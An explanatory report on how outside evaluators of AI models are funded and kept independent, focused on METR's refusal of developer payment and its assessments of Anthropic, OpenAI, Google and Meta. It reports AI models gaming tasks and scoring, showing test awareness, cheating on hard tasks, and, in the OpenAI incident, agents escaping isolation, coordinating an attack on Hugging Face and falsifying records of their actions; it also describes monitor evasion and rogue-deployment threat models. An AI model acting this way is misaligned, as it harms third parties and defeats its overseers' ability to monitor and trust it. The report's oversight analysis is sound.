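# AI evaluators that refuse developer payment and rely on philanthropy

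## Who can pay for outside tests of AI models

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its claims about their safety. These companies are mostly frontier developers, the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This testing is expensive, and the developer often pays for it. Some evaluators refuse developer payment, meaning any fee, grant or donation from such a company, and rely on donations from other sources. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit.

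Developers still run most tests of their AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's tests and risks. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outsiders help assess models for multiple developers, and some take money from those developers.

### What an evaluator does

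When TIME profiled METR in March 2024, METR's researchers were testing whether a model could do something dangerous if prompted in the right way. They had first tested whether it could earn money, acquire computing power and run copies of itself. To give the model its best chance of succeeding, they used the most effective prompts they could find, provided useful tools and trained it further on the component tasks. If it still failed, they could be fairly confident that the released version would fail too. This was easy to infer in 2024, when the models failed badly, but METR's founder, Beth Barnes, already expected METR to become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

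Some outside work involves no new tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders critique experiments the company has run. OpenAI chose this approach for its gpt-oss model because few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the experiments. The company also asks specialists in fields such as biology to try a model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helped.

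In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from evaluation and verification. An evaluation measures a property of a system or a company, and verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit does both, against agreed standards and with deep access to information that the company does not publish. Most current work is evaluation, and one reason they give is that developers have seldom made safety claims specific enough to check.

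### Why the developer holds the key

Test findings are most useful before release, when the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards. But only the developer has the model at that point, so the developer decides who can test it, how deeply and for how long.

A developer has good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. A leak could give a rival or a hostile government something that cost a fortune to build, and privacy law and export controls restrict what outsiders may see. Evaluators accept strict secrecy in return for access. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they have, and they refer to it by a codename.

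Evaluators also get different levels of access. Some may only be able to send questions and read answers. Others may see the model's reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers), test a version without the usual safeguards, or examine the model's internal workings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, but qualifies this with "where appropriate". For now, the developer mostly decides what is appropriate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public learns. Legal limits on this control are only beginning to appear. Illinois will require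 large developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028.

### What an evaluation consumes

Testing an AI model mainly requires skilled people, time, access to the model and computing power. Evaluators usually measure computing power in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and for which developers charge. Having too little of any of these four inputs changes the test's result.

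OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. When the institute raised the test's budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. An evaluator who could afford only the smaller budget would have reported much weaker performance.

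Human labour can matter as much. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded those successes.

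Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform on a test. The model's correct answers were reassuring, but in 52% of samples its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs of awareness that it was being tested, compared with none in the comparison condition. An evaluator with access only to the answers would have missed those signs.

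A developer can cover some of these costs through in-kind support, such as free tokens, compute credits, model access and office space. People disagree about how to count this support. OpenAI lists credits for model use as a form of compensation. METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and adds that it makes use of "significant free tokens" from them. Both descriptions can be accurate, but saying only that an evaluator "takes no money" leaves out any in-kind support it receives.

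### The possible payers

Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and developers currently supply most of the money for outside tests. Other arrangements are possible, and for each one it helps to ask who could stop paying after an unwelcome report.

The simplest way to fund an outside test is for the tested company to pay a fee. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. A developer that keeps this promise can still respond to a report it dislikes by hiring a different assessor next time.

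A company can instead make a grant for an evaluator's general work. The company may decline to renew the grant, though it can commit itself to funding for a limited time. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts and similar decisions. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust from which it could not take the money back. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

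Gifts from a developer's employees or investors are harder to classify. The company does not control these gifts, and a junior engineer who gives to a safety charity may well want it to be strict. But donors who own shares in the company stand to lose money if a report delays a product, and they can stop giving at any time. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier companies.

Foundations usually commit money for a fixed term, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts. It treats a technology provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. When a grant ends, the foundation can decline to renew it, and the developer has no say in that decision.

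Governments can run their own evaluators or pay private ones. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also helps fund METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A minister or legislature could cut government funding, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's findings or because a developer has lobbied for the cut.

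In a pooled fund, several contributors put in money and a separate body allocates it, so no contributor picks the recipient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. A contributor angry with one evaluator could not withdraw money from that evaluator alone, but it could leave the pool. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by making the payments compulsory, much as American law already requires public companies to finance the board that oversees their auditors.

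An evaluator might also sell its findings to insurers that have to price the risk of an AI failure, or to businesses that want to build on a model. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are especially promising customers because they lose money if an assessment is too lenient. These customers could switch evaluators, but they have less reason than the developer to resent bad news. If the evaluator also sells to developers, it could come to depend too heavily on one client. Auditing rules in other fields often treat receiving 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a specialist AI auditor could stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

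### Four things that "independence" can mean

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests over time. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access the tests depended on were at most partly independent.

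So the source of an evaluator's money settles only part of the matter. At least four questions are worth keeping apart.

- **Money.** Who pays the salaries and the running costs, and can the tested company stop the payments?
- **Access.** Can the company shut the evaluator out of its next model? Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would endanger future access.
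- **Staff ties.** Do the testers hold shares in the company, or hope for a job there? Many of the people with the right skills have worked at AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning any direct stake in the company under audit. They would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because a total ban might leave too few experts.
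- **Publication.** Who decides what the public reads? A redaction right lets a company remove specified confidential material. Editorial control is the power to decide what the report concludes.

Those two powers can be hard to tell apart. Contract clauses that OpenAI has published require an assessor to submit its work for "review and approval in writing" before publication, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which would amount to a redaction right plus a fact check, but the published clauses set no limit on the grounds for refusal.

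An invented example shows how an evaluator can have some of the four without the others. Larkfield, a nonprofit, is funded entirely by foundation grants and has never billed a developer. A developer lets it test an unreleased model for two weeks, with free tokens, under a contract that requires written approval of the report. One of Larkfield's three testers used to work for the developer and still owns shares in it. The team finds a serious fault. The developer can't cut the testers' salaries, but it can hold up the report and leave Larkfield out of the next round of testing, and the tester with the shares will lose money if the launch is delayed. A consultancy that bills the same developer by the day depends on it for income but for very little else, because the consultancy tests only the version on public sale, employs nobody with a stake in the developer, and has a contract that lets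 it publish whatever it finds.

Readers learn almost nothing about either of them from a label such as "independent". The reporting template in *Audit Cards* (2025) would help because it covers the selection process, conflicts of interest, compensation, level of access, and the time, computing power and money available.

### The case for refusing

The basic argument against developer payment does not require anyone to be corrupt. It runs as follows.

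1. A developer that chooses its own tester can choose a milder one next time.
2. A tester that lives on fees foresees this.
3. Testing leaves many matters to judgement, and a tester with a fee to lose will tend to settle them in the client's favour.
4. So reports soften. A tester that takes no developer payment has no fee to lose, and this reason for softening disappears.

Credit ratings are the standard precedent for the first step. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues blame this arrangement for ratings that did not reflect the risk.

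On the third step, the hacking tests show how much discretion a tester has. A tester could stop at 10 million tokens, report the score truthfully and still leave readers with far too low an estimate of what the model can do. This discretion is also why OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on results, though welcome, does not answer the argument. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators, likewise point out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

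The second step is less certain. A tester with many clients can lose one without much harm, and a tester known for leniency may not be believed, which would give developers little reason to buy its reports. OpenAI also defends payment, arguing that outside assessment needs stable funding. The best evidence on how much payers sway testers comes from pollution auditing and medical research, not from AI.

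One difficulty with the argument is that it applies equally to access. Whether or not a developer pays for testing, it can give its next unreleased model to a more lenient tester, and a donor-funded evaluator can foresee that as clearly as a paid one. Refusing payment removes one source of developer influence but leaves the developer's control over access.

### Three objections

Evaluators that refuse developer payment may have few other funders to turn to. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the money for outside evaluations is concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more so than chance would produce. An evaluator that depends mainly on one foundation could lose most of its budget in a single decision. But a foundation does not normally sell the model being tested, so it lacks the developer's plain interest in a mild verdict. Its influence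 is more of a risk to the evaluator's survival and choice of subjects than to its verdicts.

That choice matters if the donors also think alike. Donors motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe will probably pay for tests of catastrophic risks, and may believe an alarming result more readily than an unremarkable one. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry, and criticize plans for independent verification for focusing on catastrophe at the expense of everyday harms. They do not attribute this to donors, so that link is unproven.

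The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce has only a few hundred full-time staff across nonprofits and government institutes. They judge that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the most rigorous kind of audit. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a field that has to grow. The companies whose models need testing also compete for the same researchers, which makes the shortage worse. In an appeal for donations, Beth Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

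## METR's rule against money from AI developers

METR could ease that shortage by charging the developers whose models it tests, but it chooses not to. It does accept free tokens and model access, and the hardest question about its rule is whether these count as payment.

### From ARC Evals to the present rule

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and began working on evaluations at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, she said this work gradually became an organisation in its own right, ARC Evals. OpenAI invited the team to test an early version of GPT-4, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. Barnes thought of these evaluations as research rather than a service. When developers asked for one, the team would say that it mainly studied what evaluations should be, but could run one for practice.

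ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, a standalone nonprofit, according to *Updates*, METR's list of posts. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later described its early tests as informal pilots and disclosed that the companies had given it non-public access and compute credits. Developers therefore began giving METR free support at about the time it was founded.

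Barnes described the funding policy in more detail in her appeal for donations, apparently written in 2025. She wrote that METR had not "to date" accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, which implies that the GPT-4 and Claude pilots were unpaid too. She did not promise that this would continue, and she mentioned only payment for evaluations, so a developer's grant for METR's general research would not have contradicted her. In a footnote, she added that METR was open to donations from individual employees of developers, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

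METR has since tightened its wording. In the second half of 2026, its *Featured Research* stated that METR "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, which is a policy as well as a record. In November 2026, METR stated that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Read literally, this covers grants as well as fees, but only in the past.

METR has dropped its exception for employees. *Why donate?* now states that METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...". METR made this change between Barnes's appeal and November 2026. No title in *Updates* announces it, and METR gives no reason for it on the donation page.

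One plausible reason is that METR's work had changed. In its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November of that year, METR announced plans to assess whether each developer as a whole, not just a single model, might let AI systems escape human control. An employee's gift would then come from someone whose employer was itself the subject of the report. METR could also afford to be stricter by August 2026, when it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

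The old limit was loose enough that an evaluator with a budget of $10 million could have taken almost $5 million from the staff of companies it assessed. The old rule did bar donations from senior decision-makers, who had the most power over METR's access. Hundreds of engineers who give separately are unlikely to act together, but shares in the same company would give them all an interest in a mild report. With a complete ban, METR no longer has to judge which employees are senior or how much of their money is too much, but it also turns away donations from employees who want it to be strict.

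### METR's reasons

METR says it relies on independent money because this lets it "pursue the most promising research directions" and is "part of how we ensure that our research is as accurate as possible".

METR's history gives some support to the claim about research directions. METR wanted to work out which tests were worth running, while developers wanted someone to run them. If METR had depended on fees, it would have had to spend more of its time on developers' requests. METR also ran a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help their productivity. A company that sells such tools would be unlikely to commission that study.

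The claim about accuracy is harder to check, because METR has no paid assessments to compare with its unpaid ones. But refusing payment can help METR even if a fee would never have changed a result. Barnes told AXRP that METR was less like animal-welfare campaigners who write angry letters and more like the people who measure the air quality in the chicken barn. Those measurements are of little use to people who suspect the farmer influenced them, and most readers can't repeat METR's tests to check the results.

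By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. A good argument for payment is that when METR tests a model for free, its donors cover a cost that one of the world's richest companies would otherwise bear, and that money can't fund anything else. The donors are in effect buying credibility, so refusing payment is worth the cost only if people trust unpaid findings more, or have good reason to.

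### What the rule covers

METR's public statements deal with some kinds of support clearly and leave others open.

| Source of support | METR's public position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developer's fee for a risk assessment | Refuses |
| Developer's grant for other work | Reports that it has accepted none |
| Gift from a frontier developer's current employee | Refuses |
| Gift that such an employee directs through someone else | Refuses |
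| Gift from a former employee | Outside the ban on employee gifts |
| Gift from an investor in a developer | Outside the ban on employee gifts |
| Free tokens and model access | Accepts |
| Government grants and contracts | Accepts |

The phrase "at the direction of" extends the ban to gifts from employees' donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. Many wealthy Americans give this way. The donor puts in money or shares, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. Legally the charity makes the final gift, so a ban only on gifts "made by" employees would not cover it.

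The ban may be hard to enforce for small gifts. METR recommends that most donors use every.org, a donation platform that combines their gifts and passes them on as unrestricted money. An AI developer's employee who overlooked the notice could probably make a small gift this way without anyone at METR recognising the name. This matters little for METR's independence, since a donor it can't identify can't easily put pressure on it. A large gift is more of a concern, and METR has more reason to find out who it came from.

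A bigger gap is that the ban doesn't cover former employees. An engineer could leave a developer, keep all her shares and give METR $1 million days later without breaking the ban as METR words it. An investor who has never worked there could also give, and could own a far larger stake. METR may decline such gifts case by case, but its notice to donors bars people based only on their current job. The notice also doesn't define "frontier AI company", so a donor who works for a chip maker or a smaller AI company can't tell from it whether the ban applies.

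Government money raises different concerns. The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office don't sell AI models, so they lack a developer's reason to want a mild report. But METR advises the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks, and the office helps enforce the European Union's AI law against some of the companies that give METR access. A developer might hesitate to show its weaknesses to an organisation that also advises its regulator, even if METR keeps what it learns confidential. The money gives the office little influence over METR, because the contract is small compared with METR's donations.

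### Staff who come from developers

A rule about donations can't address employees' existing ties to AI developers. For example, the economist Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI in late 2025.

According to the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR will mitigate conflicts where possible and use its reports on companies to disclose any that remain. It can mitigate a conflict by having the person sell shares or by recusing them from the work and from discussions about it. Disclosure tells readers that a conflict exists, but they still have to guess how much it affected the result.

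Under the "reasonable person" test that many professions use, an employee has a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would have good grounds to doubt the employee's impartiality. The test doesn't require proof of bias, which is sensible because people are poor judges of their own bias and outsiders can't observe it directly.

A hypothetical researcher, Nadia, joins METR after three years at a developer called Corvane. She owns Corvane shares worth $400,000 and can't sell them until the company next arranges a sale for its shareholders. Corvane then offers METR early access to a new model. A reasonable outsider would not want Nadia to help write METR's report on the model, however honest she is, because a damaging finding could cost her a large part of her savings.

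Selling the shares would be the cleanest remedy, but Nadia has to wait. Barnes was once in a similar position because OpenAI let its shareholders sell only from time to time. She made a legally binding pledge to give 80% of her equity to Founders Pledge, a charity, and then sold all of it in 2023. She later said this was to minimise any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so she may still have owned the shares during the tests. The same pledge would reduce Nadia's own interest from $400,000 to $80,000, but most outsiders would still want her recused.

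Recusing her from work on Corvane would not be enough, because a damaging report on one of its rivals might send customers to Corvane and raise the value of her shares. Recusal is even harder for industry-wide work such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If Corvane took part in a report like that, almost any section could affect her shares. METR would have to either disclose her holding or keep her off the whole project and lose some of the expertise it hired her for.

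Suppose Nadia finally sells. She no longer has money at stake, but METR might ask her to assess a monitoring system she helped build, or one that her closest friends at Corvane now run. An outsider would probably accept her assessing parts of Corvane she had nothing to do with, but would want someone else to judge her old project. She might also hope to return to Corvane one day. METR can't stop her from hoping this, and she may not mention it.

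Legal agreements can also tie an evaluator to a developer. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a release that barred her from disparaging the company and from revealing that the clause existed. She told AXRP she had not understood it to prevent true and reasonable criticism, and that her duty of confidentiality already covered most of what she knew privately. She also said she had either not read or had forgotten any provision that let OpenAI cancel or take back her shares. A former employer with that power has leverage over a tester even if it gives her organisation no money, so a conflict check needs to cover exit agreements as well as shareholdings.

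### Are free tokens a form of payment?

Developers sell tokens, so free ones save METR money. If a developer gave METR $500,000 in cash and METR spent it all on that developer's tokens, METR would be in the same position as if the developer had given it the tokens directly. Yet METR considers free tokens acceptable, but the cash would count as developer funding, which METR says it has never accepted.

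The amounts could be substantial. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt at a task that used 100 million tokens would cost $1,000, and five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $500,000. METR estimated in its 2025 progress report that each of its three main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026, so one set of tests this size would take about a tenth of that amount.

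Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have given METR access and tokens. OpenAI counts credits for model use as compensation, so it could describe METR as compensated for risk assessments that METR describes as uncompensated, and both descriptions would be true.

METR came closest to replying to this objection in Barnes's appeal. She wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. Developers provided it for evaluations, and several also provided it for research not tied to a particular evaluation. She did not call this payment, but she conceded the objection's main point that free access gives METR something to lose.

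Her distinction between evaluations and research is useful. A developer that gives METR tokens to test its unreleased model is mostly supplying the thing to be tested. Car-safety testers can buy a car from a dealer, but nobody sells unreleased models. It would be hard to call these tokens a fee, since they don't pay anyone's salary and METR can't use them to test a competitor's model.

Tokens for METR's general research and engineering, by contrast, are payment in kind, because the developer is covering a running cost that METR would otherwise have to pay. METR's statement that it has accepted no funding therefore holds only if "funding" means money. Tokens are still a weaker incentive than cash, because staff can't take them as income and the developer can't use them to keep METR running.

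How much weaker depends on the amount, and METR says only that the tokens are "significant". It may not be free to say more. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists "lab relationships" and "funding" among the kinds of information that METR sorts by confidentiality. Barnes told AXRP in 2024 that she couldn't necessarily discuss everything developers had provided.

If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens for models already on sale, METR would lose at most the price of replacing them. METR could remove that pressure by paying for the tokens with donations, or let readers judge it by publishing the value of what each developer gives. Neither step would help with unreleased models, which METR can't buy.

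## METR's unpaid assessments of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR can't buy access to unreleased models, a developer's internal records or the time of the developer's staff, so it has to negotiate for them. It took no fee for three assessments between October 2025 and August 2026. METR reviewed the company's case that two Anthropic models were unlikely to commit sabotage, studied the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside four companies, and investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. It published criticism each time, but the developers had some control over what it could examine or publish.

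### Anthropic's sabotage report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. On 20 August, Anthropic gave the draft to a small team at METR and asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and the planned redactions.

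METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by its own staff, and evidence from its earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, including that training had never directly penalised the model for reasoning traces about deception or other misbehaviour. A model penalised for such traces may learn to leave that reasoning out and still act on it, so clean traces would be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

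Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the public version could not have checked this. But a paid reviewer with the same access could have asked the same question, so the correction shows the value of access more than the value of refusing payment.

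METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers itself. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and found no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

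METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but raised three objections it classed as significant. Opus 4 might have bad goals without writing about them. It might recognise a test without showing it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. And Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting its training data. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's tendencies and about how reliably the company could monitor it.

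A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR says both sides informally understood that Anthropic would check for confidential information and would not have approval over conclusions about safety. Anthropic made no changes, but METR couldn't publish the company's answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on METR's account of them.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to its own report and found them justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material about differences between models, and the final report included more on this. The review was a mild test of METR's independence because its overall verdict suited Anthropic. An informal understanding about what a company may cut is more likely to fail when the verdict is damaging.

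### Four companies in one report

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was METR's own project, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI chose to join. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour.

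The report focused on the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

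*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a programming task on which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts when the task was hard enough. Rein got past Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort, although METR thought current models would find this very hard. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day of its discovery. METR also reported some reassuring evidence, that it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

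Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* includes part of the announcement in which METR summarised the terms of the assessments. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. No company had editorial control over the public report, but any company could withdraw silently.

A company that controls what evidence METR can publish can make METR's criticism vaguer and less convincing, but it can't make METR reverse it. Suppose METR had found that a company's monitoring missed half of the dangerous actions in a test. The company could have refused to let METR publish the figure, but METR could still have written that the monitoring was weak. Readers would then have had to take METR's word for it.

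Covering four companies in one report lets METR describe an industry-wide problem without exposing any company's secrets, but readers may not learn which company's problem is worst. 80,000 Hours notes that METR didn't disclose whether it tested Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most talked-about model.

The silent exit is a bigger weakness because it can hide a company's results altogether. Suppose six companies join an exercise like this, METR finds serious faults at three of them, and two of those three leave. The published report would cover four companies, one with serious faults, so readers would see a rate of 25% when the true rate was 50%. The report would mislead readers even if every sentence in it were accurate and METR were free to write its own conclusions.

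Nothing suggests that a company left silently in 2026. All four named companies stayed, even though METR's main conclusion was unwelcome and applied to each of them. But readers who wonder why xAI or Amazon is missing can't tell whether those companies were never asked, declined or left. Letting companies leave silently probably makes them easier to recruit, since joining carries less risk of a bad headline. METR could keep most of this benefit and still warn readers by publishing how many companies started, though with so few frontier developers, even that number might reveal which one had left.

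METR planned a second round for later in 2026 with any companies willing to take part. A company that disliked the first report could therefore skip the second round without having to withdraw.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

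OpenAI brought the three into its own investigation while it was still under way. It agreed terms with them on 29 July, the day after METR published its views on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days. Elsewhere, METR describes such support only as "significant", without giving a figure.

The agents' records were too long for people to read, so the investigators needed the credits to have AI agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the analysis. METR's donors could have paid for the use of a publicly sold model, but the team also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast they could use it and switch off safeguards that had been getting in the way. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it might have misled them about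 other agents' behaviour, though they noticed no case of this.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking tests had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

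The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, some of which OpenAI provided.

| Access METR recommends | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
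| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Not among the data provided |

OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it stopped METR from testing whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

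The transcripts were much less complete at first. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. The team then proposed a broader set of data, but offered to publish without it as long as it could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the quicker option and invited the team back to clarify what it had.

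After the second visit, the team warned in its draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI checked and found that the transcripts captured only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and invited the investigators back again. The final collection covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

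OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the investigators also had some leverage. They could publish a prominent warning that their data was incomplete, which would have made the report less useful to OpenAI as proof of its openness. A paid evaluator could have insisted on the same warning, but it would have risked its fee as well as future access.

According to the resulting report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. Some also worked on falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this.

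OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning traces, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details about the main model's training and use. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

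OpenAI gave feedback or redactions on drafts four times. Wijk and colleagues say they made corrections in response and also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they say that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They also worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

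OpenAI could delete facts from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* and ask for a gentler tone, but nothing in the published terms let it dictate a finding. Some readers still thought the terms disqualified the report. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that nobody should call the work independent, which overstates OpenAI's power. The commenter's stronger point was that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

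The narrow scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the investigation. He wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues had reported hearing from several researchers that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. But the team had agreed not to investigate whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. If they had been free to follow up what they heard, they might have found the website themselves.

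### Losing access instead of income

None of the four companies could have cut a METR researcher's salary over these reports, but any of them could have declined to work with METR again. METR can test publicly available models without a developer's cooperation, as it has done with the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. But it would lose nearly everything that made these three assessments informative, including unreleased models, private incident reports, staff interviews and the chance to test monitoring from the inside.

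Losing access could also eventually reduce METR's income. METR emphasized its "unprecedented access" to models and information in its progress report to supporters, and donors who give because of that access may give less if METR loses it. A developer therefore has some indirect influence over METR's income, though withdrawing access would have a much weaker and slower effect than refusing to renew a contract.

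A developer that shut METR out would also risk embarrassment. Companies change contractors for many ordinary reasons, and few people notice. But if OpenAI had refused to work with METR after the August report, journalists and senators would have asked why, and METR would still have had the other developers. This risk gives METR some protection that doesn't depend on its funding. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report weakened that protection because it let a company leave unnoticed.

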